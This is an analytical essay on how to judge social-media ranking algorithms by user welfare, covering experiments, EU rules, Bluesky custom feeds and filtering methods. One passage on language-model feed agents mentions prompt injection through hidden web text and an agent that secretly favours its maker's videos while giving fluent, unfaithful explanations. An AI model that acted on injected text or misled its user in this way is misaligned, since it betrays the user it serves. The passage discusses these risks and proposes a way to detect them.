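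Under Sugden's criterion, Ana is better off with a choice of three feeds than with any one of them, however the feed changes what she likes. But the criterion also allows starting her on the quarrel feed, provided she can leave, and after six months she may not want to leave.

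## Whether users can choose well among ranking algorithms

A user who is free to leave the quarrel feed still has to recognise a better one. Offering her several rankers enlarges her opportunity set, which is enough to satisfy Sugden's criterion. It also produces the choices between whole feeds needed to apply Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Scholars call third-party services that rank or moderate posts "middleware", because they sit between the platform and the user. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites an example from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, a filter from a coalition of universities that would vouch for the reliability of sources. There is little evidence on whether users can tell a good ranker from a bad one.

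### A laboratory test with lotteries

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with lotteries instead of posts, because an experimenter can estimate what a lottery is worth to a particular person. Each participant first stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing, known as her certainty equivalent. This is $5 for someone neutral about risk, less for a cautious person and more for someone who enjoys risk. From this one answer, Schleef estimated the participant's utility from any other lottery.

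She then made 20 choices, each from a list of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with various probabilities. One ranker selected and ordered the lotteries by her estimated utility. The other stood for a platform with interests of its own, and used

Score = estimated utility − expected payout

with both terms rescaled to make them comparable. The expected payout is what the lottery costs the platform on average. Suppose a cautious participant likes a safe lottery that pays $5 on average exactly as much as a risky one that pays $6 on average. The platform's ranker puts the safe one higher because it is a dollar cheaper to supply.

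Participants used each ranker for ten rounds, in random order. They saw the rankers labelled Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2, with no explanation of what either did. Each participant then received $1 and a slider that set her chance of getting each ranker for ten more rounds. An even chance was free, and each percentage point away from it cost 2 cents, so getting one ranker for certain cost the whole dollar.

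The final sample had 284 people. Under the platform's ranker, people near the middle of the range of risk attitudes chose lotteries with an expected value about $0.70 lower per round. The certainty equivalent of their choices, which accounts for their attitudes to risk, was about $0.57 lower.

Participants did respond to the difference between the lists. They chose the first lottery 44.6% of the time under the better ranker and 21.3% of the time under the platform's ranker, where they also went about two places further down the list. But they spent 18 seconds on a choice under either ranker, so they don't seem to have learned that they could trust the better list and skip the reading.

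Participants paid an average of $0.14 for the better ranker, raising their chance of getting it from 50% to 57%. Their payments had little to do with what the ranker was worth to each of them. They paid about 8 cents more for each extra dollar of gain per choice, and the margin of error includes zero. The gain, the time saved, the person's attitude to risk and the order of the labels together explained only 3% of the variation in payments.

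### How much the payments reveal

The prices in the experiment make this result hard to interpret. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards a participant's bonus, so the better ranker was worth about 70 cents to her. Moving from an even chance of getting it to certainty was worth half of that, 35 cents, but cost a dollar. She therefore maximised her earnings by paying nothing, and Schleef designed the task so that paying nothing was best whatever her attitude to risk.

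Perfectly rational people would all have left the slider in the middle, however much each stood to gain, so the weak link between payment and value doesn't by itself show that people chose badly. Better evidence of bad choices is that they paid 14 cents on average for seven percentage points worth about 5 cents, and that the people who overpaid were not reliably those with the most to gain. If certainty had cost 10 cents instead of a dollar, anyone to whom the better ranker was worth more than 20 cents should have bought it, and we could learn much more from the payments.

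The group averages also make the participants look less confused. The most cautious people paid about 1 cent on average, and the most risk-loving paid nearly 40. Schleef's estimates imply that someone with a certainty equivalent of $2 lost about 12 cents of expected value per round under the platform's ranker, while someone with a certainty equivalent of $8 lost about $1.18. Measured by her own liking for risk, however, the second person lost only about 30 cents. Perhaps people judged the rankers by the average prize, which they could roughly work out from the list. The most risk-loving group was small, though, so its average is uncertain.

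Participants also had only about three minutes with each ranker, and they didn't find out what they had won until the end. Schleef argues that choosing was still easier in the laboratory than in real life, because the lotteries differed only in their probabilities. He expects people to do worse with products that differ in many ways. This seems right for a single comparison, but a user of a real feed sees the posts immediately, can try a ranker for months, and can ask her friends which one they use.

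Even taken at face value, the result does not justify leaving everyone with the platform's ranker. Choosing between the two rankers by coin toss would gain the average participant about 35 cents a round compared with always using the platform's. Participants' own choices gained them about 40 cents, before subtracting what they paid, so almost all of the benefit came from having a second ranker rather than from skill in choosing it. Giving everyone the better ranker would have gained them 70 cents.

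The result is more worrying for anyone who expects competition to improve rankers, because a company has little reason to build a ranker that serves users better if they will hardly pay more for it. Schleef suggests that platforms could offer better recommendations for a fee, since people were willing to pay something. That might be profitable, but it would also give the platform a reason to keep its free ranker poor.

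### The option that European law requires

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The rule applies to platforms with over 45 million users in the EU (European Commission, 2025, *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online*). In August 2025, the Commission was still looking for information on how many people want a different ranking. It invited bids for research into how often users change their recommender settings, including by switching to the non-profiled feed. Fabbri (2026) reports this in *Ineffective by design* and asks whether people will use such controls at all.

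The number of users who switched would have been weak evidence anyway, because of how platforms presented the option. In April 2025 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom objected that users of Facebook and Instagram could not make the alternative feed their default (*We filed a complaint against Meta*, 2025). Both apps went back to the profiled feed at the start of every session, and sometimes when a user moved between sections, so users had to switch again each time. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to save users' choice, on the grounds that asking them repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

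On YouTube, users who turn off profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history, according to EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that has filed a complaint about this. Most people would choose any ranking over that, so we can't infer what they think of YouTube's recommendations from their decision to leave profiling on.

Official audits missed the problem at Meta. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes auditors who found the option on Facebook and Instagram "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court applied the same legal test and found that Meta had failed it. The paper criticises such audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

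Meta's response to the court makes it possible to compare Dutch users with those elsewhere in the EU. On 6 January 2026 it introduced a more accessible and lasting option for Dutch users, while the others kept the old design. If many more Dutch users now stay on the non-profiled feed, the earlier figures reflected the interface more than people's preferences. Fabbri adds that Meta kept about 4% of users on the old version until at least mid-March while it fixed bugs. If Meta picked them at random, they can serve as a control group.

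The comparison would still show only whether people want one narrow alternative, a feed without profiling. The DSA Observatory, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, doubts that a completely non-personalised feed is very useful. A user who tries one for a week and then returns to the personalised feed may have chosen well.

### Two tabs on X

X has offered a simpler choice, between the "For you" tab, which an algorithm ranks, and the chronological "Following" tab. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of active American users in which 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. These figures are self-reported by members of a survey panel, but they suggest that a sizeable minority will switch away from a default when the alternative is easy to reach.

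Gauthier and colleagues then paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Neither switch had a significant effect on self-reported well-being. So the three quarters who stayed with the default may not have lost much, at least by that measure and over that period.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative views on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues give this as part of the explanation for the difference.

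Adding a ranker may not leave the old options unchanged. A chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows. If Ana tries the algorithm for two months and follows thirty new accounts, her chronological feed will include their posts when she returns to it. Sugden would presumably reply that she followed them herself and can unfollow them. But she can't learn which ranker suits her without trying both, and the trial may change what she is comparing.

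### Custom feeds on Bluesky

The largest experiment with middleware is on Bluesky, a social network that since 2023 has let anyone build a feed and offer it to other users. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 of these feeds in January 2026. An earlier paper, *Bluesky* (2024), counted 39,639, so the number of feeds more than doubled in about two years.

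Demand is much more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues use likes as a proxy for subscriptions because Bluesky's protocol doesn't reveal who views a feed. Only 49,069 of the feeds had any likes. Among those, the median was three likes, and just 121 feeds had more than a thousand.

The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total, and Zhou and colleagues found 33.2 million accounts, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked a feed. The true share is lower, perhaps much lower, because many people like more than one feed. Users who liked any feed in 2024 liked nearly fifteen on average. However, many accounts are dormant, and people can use a feed without liking it, so regular users may rely on custom feeds more than this share suggests.

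The choice also differs from Schleef's. Most custom feeds collect posts that contain keywords about a topic such as gardening or a video game. Picking one is more like choosing a topic than judging how well different algorithms rank the same posts. Few people can build anything more ambitious. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators, mostly unpaid hobbyists. Some admitted that they weren't sure how their own filters worked and that they changed them as little as possible.

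A more elaborate feed shows what people do when they can try a ranker freely. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, built a feed that shows each user only those posts by people they follow that are about research papers. Between March and September 2025 it had about 1,000 users a day, nearly all of whom had heard of it by word of mouth. About half of those who got past their first five visits hardly came back after the first week. The others used it almost as much in their sixteenth week as in their second.

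This is roughly what we would expect if people can tell from experience whether a feed suits them. The users knew what the feed was for, tried it, and kept it or dropped it. Return visits can also come from habit, but a feed of academic papers seems less likely than most to cause compulsive use. The users were also a specialised group who knew what they were looking for, whereas Ana may not know what she wants from her evening.

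### Letting an agent choose the posts

Perhaps Ana shouldn't have to compare rankers. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, propose that she tell a language model what she wants in ordinary words. As her agent, the model would search the web and several social networks, judge posts by reading them instead of tracking who clicked on them, and put together a single feed. Ana could ask why it had shown her something and correct its description of her preferences.

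Lazar and colleagues think middleware has largely stalled because platforms won't share the behavioural data that conventional rankers need. An agent that ranks posts by interpreting their content could work without this data, so small companies or individuals could run one. In support, they cite research in which plain-language preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts ratings from patterns in other users' ratings. Zhou and colleagues report that by September 2026 Bluesky's own team was testing a tool that helps people create feeds with AI.

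Schleef's participants had to infer what each ranker was doing from its lists. The proposal would remove that obstacle, but users would have to give more instructions. Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority use the controls that platforms already provide, and concede that there is "no easy solution" to this burden. *Recommended Selves* calls it a central challenge that users often do not want to express their preferences. An agent could ask Ana fewer questions, but then it would have to infer more from her behaviour, much as existing feeds do.

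Her instructions may also conflict. Lazar and colleagues want the agent to serve "considered preferences", the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. This is preference purification again, and it has the same problem of deciding between what she wants on Sunday and what she wants at midnight.

Ana also has to choose the agent. An agent that secretly favours its maker's videos could give fluent reasons for every recommendation, and Lazar and colleagues accept that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. They warn of prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page hijacks the agent that reads it. Ana might find a biased agent harder to detect than a biased list, because the agent can argue with her. Its explanations would help most if somebody else could check them, for example by giving the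 agent the same instructions for many invented users and looking for posts it favours that the instructions don't call for.

### What follows if people choose badly

If better experiments confirm that most users can't identify the ranker that serves them best, that would undermine the instrumental case for offering a choice of rankers, which is that people will pick what is good for them. A regulator who cares about users' sleep or anger would then do better to set requirements for the default ranking than to add a menu of alternatives.

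Sugden's case for giving users a menu of ranking algorithms doesn't rely on their choosing well, so evidence about the outcomes of their choices can't refute it. A critic can still object that opportunity matters less than Sugden thinks.

But why people choose badly does matter to him, because an option counts only if a person has the power to bring it about. Schleef's participants could choose "Algorithm 1", but with so little information they probably could not deliberately choose "the ranker that doesn't favour the platform". Two unlabelled buttons give Ana less opportunity than two with honest descriptions. She has no less opportunity if she reads the descriptions and still picks the ranker that keeps her up late.

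Uninformed choices are also weak evidence under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, for the same reason that clicks on misleading headlines are. So if a company offers a menu of rankers with obscure names, it can't treat the most popular one as the one its users prefer.

### What a decisive trial would measure

Field trials have shown that outsiders can re-rank a real feed and change how people react. Gauthier and colleagues describe one in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in X's feed, which affected users' feelings towards the other political side. But the researchers chose the ranking, so the trial didn't measure how well users would have chosen.

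To find that out, researchers could give some users ranker A, give others ranker B, and let a third group choose after a month with each. All assignments would be random, and the rankers would draw on the same posts, so that nobody was simply choosing a subject. The main result would be

Value of choice = average outcome when users choose − average outcome under the best single ranker

Suppose half of users score 8 out of 10 for welfare with a news ranker and 4 with a comedy ranker, and the other half score the reverse. If everyone has to use the same ranker, average welfare is 6. If everyone picks the ranker that suits them, the average is 8, so the value of choice is 2. If only three quarters pick the ranker that suits them, the value of choice is 1, and if people choose at random, it is zero. In Schleef's experiment, one ranker was at least about as good as any other for almost everybody,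 so choice could hardly have raised average welfare, however well people chose. To test the value of choice fairly, a trial needs rankers that suit different people.

The researchers would also vary how they offer the choice. Some users would see plain descriptions of the rankers and others only their names, to test whether poor choices come from poor information. Each ranker would be the default for half the group. A small charge or reward for switching, set well below the likely benefit, would show how strongly people prefer one ranker to the other.

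Users' choices have to be judged by some outcome other than the choice itself, or users would choose well by definition. Likes are unsuitable because they seem to depend on a post's position in the feed. Greenwood and Garg found that users were four times as likely to like the first post in their feed as one that never rose above fifth place, even though the feed was ordered by time rather than quality. Researchers could instead ask whether people wanted to see the posts they got, how long they had meant to stay and how they slept. These measures may conflict, in which case whether people choose well will depend on which measure we think matters.

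The same trial could supply the data that a choice-based standard needs if each person chose again at different hours and under each default. Ana might choose inconsistently even if she understands both rankers perfectly. The researchers should also record whom people follow before and after each month and vary which ranker comes first, because using the first ranker may change what people want from the second.

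Bluesky already allows most of this. Each time someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's operator and displays the list of posts the operator returns, so the operator can assign rankers at random without the company's help. But the operator can't see which other feeds she opens, so if she stops using this one, researchers will have to ask her whether she found something better.

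## Which standards a feed designer can put into practice

A company can use a trial to choose between two rankers, but someone first has to design a ranker worth testing, and the standards differ in how much they help with that. A utility model gives a complete ranking if the designer accepts its assumptions, while Sugden's criterion is mostly a guide to what the designer should not take away from users.

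### P* as a procedure

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion looks easy to turn into code because it refers only to choices. The designer would first have to settle which choices count.

1. Define the options. Posts are too numerous and short-lived to compare one by one, so the designer groups them into types, such as comedy clips and quarrel threads.
2. List the conditions that may sway a choice without being part of what the user gets, such as the hour, the order on the screen and the default.
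3. Randomise the conditions. The company can assign order and default at random. It can't assign the hour at which Ana opens the app, but it can spread its test screens evenly over the hours when she does.
4. Record choices from screens that show several types at once, so that each pick turns something down.
5. Exclude a type if the user never picks it when some other type is available, and that other type is among tonight's candidates.
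6. Rank the rest by a second rule.

For Ana, step 5 removes the quarrel thread, because she never picks it over comedy. That leaves comedy and news for the second rule to rank. Comedy comes first if the rule uses minutes (9 to 4), and news comes first if it uses her predicted survey answers from the earlier example (0.8 to 0.5).

The exclusion can't be permanent. On a night with no fresh comedy, there is nothing Ana always chooses over the quarrel thread, since she picks it over news at midnight, so the thread returns to the feed. Her preferences may also change during a long session. She may prefer comedy to a quarrel at the start of the evening but feel differently after ten comedy clips. If so, what she has just watched is another condition to test.

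P* ranks one of Ana's three pairs. Bernheim and Taubinsky don't give the share of pairs it typically ranks for real people, and say only that P* "may not be very discerning" where inconsistencies are pervasive. P* will also tend to rank fewer pairs if the designer tests more conditions that might sway Ana. Suppose Ana has a 20% chance of going against her usual favourite in a pair, independently in each condition. Her choices would then agree across three conditions for 52% of pairs, but across ten conditions for only 11%.

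### Slips, sample sizes and swipes

As a hypothetical example, suppose Ana always prefers comedy to the quarrel but taps the wrong item 1% of the time. After 500 observations, the chance that the log contains at least one choice of the quarrel over comedy is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the company takes "never chosen" literally, mistaken taps will almost certainly eliminate her only P* relation.

Bernheim and Taubinsky allow analysts to fill in choices they haven't observed, for instance with a statistical model, but this doesn't solve the problem. The usual models give every option on the screen some probability of being chosen, however small. The company therefore needs a threshold, such as treating a type as never chosen if Ana picks it less than 5% of the time. But a user who really wants a quarrel one night in fifty looks the same in the log as one who mis-taps one time in fifty. Any threshold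 that discards the mis-taps also discards the first user's deliberate choices, which P* was meant to preserve.

The company also needs enough data to apply the threshold. If it sees no contrary choices in 300 observations, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Twenty types of content form 190 pairs, which gives 570 combinations of pair and condition if there are three conditions. At 300 observations each, the company would need 171,000 observations per user. If Ana answered 50 test screens a day, this would take more than nine years.

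It would help somewhat to loosen the test by taking 100 observations per combination and allowing one contrary choice. A pair with a 1% slip rate would pass about 74% of the time, and a pair with a 5% contrary rate about 4% of the time. The test would still take 57,000 observations, or three years. Showing five types per screen would save more observations, since each screen contains ten pairs. But if Ana picks news from such a screen, the company learns little about whether she would choose comedy over the quarrel.

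The company could instead pool similar users. A thousand of them would need to supply only 171 observations each, but the result would describe an average person. Suppose 97 users in 100 always prefer comedy and three always prefer quarrels. The pooled contrary rate is 3%, which is under the 5% threshold, so the filter removes quarrels even for the three users who always prefer them. The company can guard against this by checking whether a few users make most of the contrary choices and exempting those users from the filter.

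The last obstacle is deciding what counts as a choice. Ana stays on the quarrel thread for 12 minutes with comedy one swipe away. If staying counts as choosing the quarrel over comedy, her only P* relation disappears, so the filter excludes nothing.

There are two good arguments against counting it. First, Ana usually doesn't know what the next swipe will bring, so she has turned down an unknown post, not a comedy clip. Second, the rest of a thread she has started is a different option from a thread she hasn't opened. But the first argument fails if the app shows a preview of the next clip, and the company decides whether to show previews. The company should therefore write down its definition of a choice before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to pick the definition that protects its longest sessions.

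P* requires far fewer choices when comparing two whole feeds, because there is only one pair. With three conditions, 900 choices are enough. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest evaluating a policy from the most and the least favourable frames. A company could ask users at different hours how much they would want to be paid to give up a new feed, and launch it only if the amount is positive even at the least favourable hour.

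However, nobody can try two feeds for a month each 300 times, so the 900 choices would have to come from about 900 people. The threshold would then allow for users who disagree as well as for slips. Even so, P* seems much better suited to approving launches or comparing a few content types than to ranking posts.

### What a utility estimate has to assume

A utility model gives each item a number, so it ranks every pair of items. To use these numbers in its objective, the company has to accept several assumptions that it can't confirm from its logs.

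The system that Anwar and colleagues propose is a useful case because they state these assumptions openly. Besides assuming that ratings reflect an item's real value more than choices do, they assume that the company can work back from a rating to the score behind it. It must also know when a user left for something off the platform. It needn't know what she left for, but it must assume that the appeal of such alternatives follows a known distribution, and that their appeal is unrelated to their value. It then learns their average value from users, perhaps through brief surveys about their lives off the platform. The objective for a single recommendation is

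Expected value = P(she picks it) × its value + P(she doesn't) × average value of the alternatives

Suppose news is worth 8 to Ana and she picks it 25% of the time when it is shown, while comedy is worth 5 and she picks it 80% of the time. If she would otherwise use another app worth 3, showing news gives her an average of 4.25 and showing comedy gives her 4.6, so the system shows comedy. If she would otherwise get sleep worth 6, the averages are 6.5 for news and 5.2 for comedy, so it shows news. News ranks higher once the alternative is worth more than about 3.6. What the system shows Ana can therefore depend on her answers to a short survey about her evenings, even if the posts stay the same.

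The assumption that appeal and value are unrelated looks weak in the cases that matter most. Online gambling, for example, is appealing but worth little. If the alternatives that draw Ana away tend to be like this, the average value of all her alternatives overstates what she gets when she leaves.

A designer may be able to improve these estimates but must still say which part of the model represents welfare, as the two models of Ana showed.

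### A worked case: suggesting places to go

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* shows what a utility estimate can do inside a recommender once somebody has settled what utility is. The recommender suggests outings, such as a restaurant or a museum. An outing's net utility is the enjoyment of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there. The recommender estimates this and applies one of two tests before it suggests a place:

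Positive Utility Probability: P(net utility ≥ 0) ≥ α

Regret Minimisation: expected (net utility of the best available place − net utility of this place) ≤ ε

The first test guards against outings that leave the user worse off than not going, and the second against decent outings that displace better ones. Both tests are filters, like step 5 of the P* procedure. The system uses its ordinary score, which draws on signals such as ratings and popularity, to rank the places that pass, and makes no suggestion if none do.

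The paper tests them on 250 simulated travellers in an invented city. The system learns from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the results are from day 60, averaged over five runs.

| System | Mean net utility | Outings with negative utility | Travellers worse off than without a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | n/a |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
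| Positive Utility Probability, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret Minimisation, ε = 0.94 | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender left 43.8% of travellers better off and harmed almost as many. The two filters closed about half of the gap in mean utility between the ordinary recommender and one with perfect knowledge. Regret Minimisation reduced the share of harmed travellers by about 21%. The paper's text gives these figures as two-thirds and roughly 30%, but its tables don't support them.

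Both filters achieved this partly by withholding suggestions more often. Regret Minimisation withheld a suggestion 45% of the time and Positive Utility Probability 62%, compared with 33% for the ordinary recommender. A travel app can withhold suggestions because the traveller will still find somewhere to go, but a feed has to show something.

The paper also varied 35 settings one at a time, and the filters beat the ordinary recommender in 34 cases. The exception was when the system's uncertainty about each user was doubled. Mean utility under Regret Minimisation then fell to 0.065, below the ordinary recommender's 0.083, while Positive Utility Probability with α = 0.3 still reached 0.228. This exception matters for a real company because it knows little about new users.

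The simulated travellers can choose by habit or rule of thumb, but each has a single true utility, and their feedback is based on it. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether satisfaction reports measure welfare for someone like Ana. It does show that a fairly crude filter can help a lot if they do.

The tests also apply to a feed if we weigh Ana's time against the benefits. Suppose each minute she spends counts as one unit against the benefits, and the company's estimates have a standard error of 5. The benefits are invented, and the minutes come from the earlier example.

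| | Benefit | Minutes | Net utility | P(net utility ≥ 0) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 7 | 4 | 3 | 73% | 0 |
| Comedy | 10 | 9 | 1 | 58% | 2 |
| Quarrel | 9 | 12 | −3 | 27% | 6 |

With α at 0.5, the quarrel fails, and Ana gets comedy if the company ranks the other two by minutes. With α at 0.6, comedy fails too, so she gets news. The result of the regret test also depends on its threshold. She gets comedy if ε is 3 and news if it is 1. The simulation could compare thresholds by the travellers' true utility, but a company can't observe that, so its choice of threshold may by itself decide the disputed case.

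When α is below one half, the filter also becomes more permissive the less the company knows about the user. If the standard error doubles to 10, the probability that the quarrel leaves Ana no worse off rises from 27% to 38%, so the quarrel passes a test with α at 0.3. A designer who wants the system to be cautious with unfamiliar users should set α above one half and accept that the system will often have nothing to recommend.

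### Requirements an audit could check

Sugden's criterion and the process rules are easier to write as product requirements because the company has to know what Ana can do, not what she prefers. An outside auditor could check most of them with test accounts.

| Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|
| An update removes no option | Compare the rankers, filters and reachable posts before and after it |
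| A user's choice of ranker lasts | Select a ranker, close and reopen the app twenty times, and see which one runs |
| Controls do what they promise | Give two accounts the same history, mute quarrels on one, and compare the next 1,000 posts |
| Notices are true | Compare a sample of notifications with the events they report |
| Descriptions are informative | Show people a description and two feeds, and count how often they match it to the right feed |

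A satisfaction survey can't replace the third check. Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control is different from having control. They cite evidence that placebo controls, which do nothing, may make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice even large effects of controls that work. An auditor therefore has to measure what the button does to the feed.

Sampling limits apply here too. An auditor who checks 300 notifications and finds none false can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all notifications are false. On a platform that sends 100 million notifications a day, almost a million could still be false. An auditor who wants a stronger guarantee would have to read the code that generates the notifications.

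These requirements leave the designer to decide how to rank posts, how many taps away a post can be and still count as reachable, and whether deleting spam counts as removing an option. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a user asks for dieting videos and the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder. They ask whether refusing her request would be reasonable or even obligatory. A rule against removing options favours giving her the videos, so a designer who disagrees needs an exception and a reason for it.

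### Users who play to the algorithm

A company that honestly explains how its ranking works may change the user behaviour it learns from. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. Each of the 657 people in the final sample listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

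Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, and this changed their behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they strategise on real platforms. Some ignore content they like so the platform won't show them too much of it, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't be the main explanation. That seems right for the effect of expecting recommendations, but it is less clear for the effect of the descriptions, because the researchers found no significant evidence that the descriptions mattered more to people who expected recommendations. Some participants may simply have used the buttons that the instructions mentioned. Either way, a like means something different once users have read that likes count, so data from one ranker may mislead a company about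 how people will behave under another.

Users who choose with future recommendations in mind can distort the results of both P* and utility models. Ana may skip a quarrel she would enjoy because she fears getting fifty more. The P* procedure would count this as a choice against the quarrel, although she was also rejecting its consequences for her feed. Her skip may reflect a considered judgement about the feed she wants, but it doesn't show whether she would choose the quarrel on its own. She may also give a dull news item five stars to get more news, which would lead a utility model to overrate that item.

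The company could try to get candid choices by promising that test screens won't affect Ana's feed, but it can't honestly promise this if it uses those screens to decide what to filter. It could instead ask a separate panel and apply the results only to other people, but users also try to influence what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

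Such behaviour needn't be harmful. Fedorova and colleagues show that when a recommender knows too little about a minority's tastes, users from the majority can improve the minority's recommendations by boosting something the minority likes. In their simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, readers of popular books added niche titles to their shelves. This improved recommendations for readers of those niche titles with very little loss of overall accuracy.

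With pooled P* data, a coordinated minority can easily stop almost any item from being excluded, but can get almost none excluded. Suppose the pooled contrary rate for comedy over quarrels is 1% and the threshold is 5%. A group that makes just over 4% of the recorded choices can end the exclusion of quarrels for everyone by picking them every time. The same group would find it very hard to get comedy excluded, because at least 95% of all choices would have to go against it. This asymmetry may be safer than the reverse, but it also benefits people who profit from quarrels.

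Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect the people and firms that supply content to behave more strategically than those who consume it. If a filter excludes quarrel threads, the people who post them have a reason to make them look like comedy to the software that classifies posts. Anwar and colleagues are more hopeful and expect their system to encourage creators to make more enriching content. Either could happen, depending on whether creators find it easier to make better videos or to manipulate the estimate.

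### Combining the standards

Of the approaches considered here, utility estimates and predicted survey answers can rank everything, but both rest on disputable assumptions. A company can limit the harm from a wrong assumption by using such a score to decide only what the other standards leave open. It would first rule out deception and broken controls, then use P* to exclude dominated types, and rank the rest by a survey or utility score. It would also let users switch to other rankers, including one without the filter.

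The earlier formula, which adds Ana's predicted survey answer to her expected minutes, ranks the quarrel thread first if the weight on the answer is below 3. The P* filter prevents this at any weight, as long as there is comedy to show. The choice between comedy and news still changes at a weight of about 16.7, so a badly chosen weight can still put those two in the wrong order for Ana.

The filter can compare only the posts it receives. If an earlier stage gathers posts by predicted engagement, it may deliver two hundred quarrels and no comedy, and then nothing dominates the quarrels. The designer therefore has to reserve places among the candidates for other types of post. The filter can also prevent the company from collecting evidence that an exclusion was wrong. Once the app stops showing Ana quarrels alongside comedy, she can't choose quarrels over comedy, which is the choice that would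 bring them back. The company should therefore keep showing excluded types on a small share of test screens, perhaps 1%.

Scoring posts one at a time can fail even if every estimate is right. Boutilier and colleagues stress that users get utility from using a recommender over a long time, not from a single item. Each of thirty clips may be worth two minutes of Ana's time, yet the hour she spends watching them makes her lose sleep. A designer who scores single posts should also ask users about whole evenings, and lower the scores of posts that tend to appear in evenings they regret.

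The standards conflict over whether to offer users a choice of rankers. For Sugden, adding a ranker is always an improvement. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, adding a tempting option can make a user arbitrarily worse off, because she may pick it over something much better. If Ana can switch to the unfiltered ranker with one tap at midnight, she may undo the filter whenever it would have mattered. If the switch takes effect only the next morning, the company has taken an option away from her at midnight. The company could make switches immediate by default and let her choose a delay in advance. This default leans towards Sugden, and somebody who worries more about temptation would make the delay the default. The switch also needs a plain description, because Schleef's participants chose poorly between unlabelled rankers.

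A company could immediately adopt the audited requirements and the lasting choice of ranker without any new theory of its users. Survey scores would come next, because a small sample of users is enough to train them. P* would be useful for launches and for a short list of content types. A full utility model should probably come last, since the most depends on it and it is the hardest to check.

| Standard | Data it needs | Rule or objective | How often it decides | Judgement left to the designer |
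|---|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Repeated choices between the same options under every condition that counts | Exclude an option if the user never picks it over another one on offer | One of Ana's three pairs; less often as conditions multiply | Which conditions count, what counts as a choice, and how many slips to forgive |
| Model-based welfare | Choices, plus ratings or return visits, and often the value of alternatives | Maximise estimated utility, or filter by it | Almost always | Which part of the model is welfare, and how sure to be before recommending |
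| Users' own judgement | Survey answers from a sample of users | Add the predicted answer to the score | Almost always, once the designer sets its weight | Which question to ask, when to ask it, and how much weight to give it |
| Opportunity criterion | A list of what users can reach and change | Add options and remove none | When a change only adds or only removes; never between two orders of the same posts | What counts as reachable, and what the default is |
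| Process constraints | Tests of notices, controls and descriptions | Rule out rankings that deceive or trap users | Only when a ranking breaks a rule | How much users must understand |
| Combined design | Smaller amounts of all of these | Constrain, filter, score, and let users switch | Almost always, mostly through the score | Which standard prevails when two conflict |
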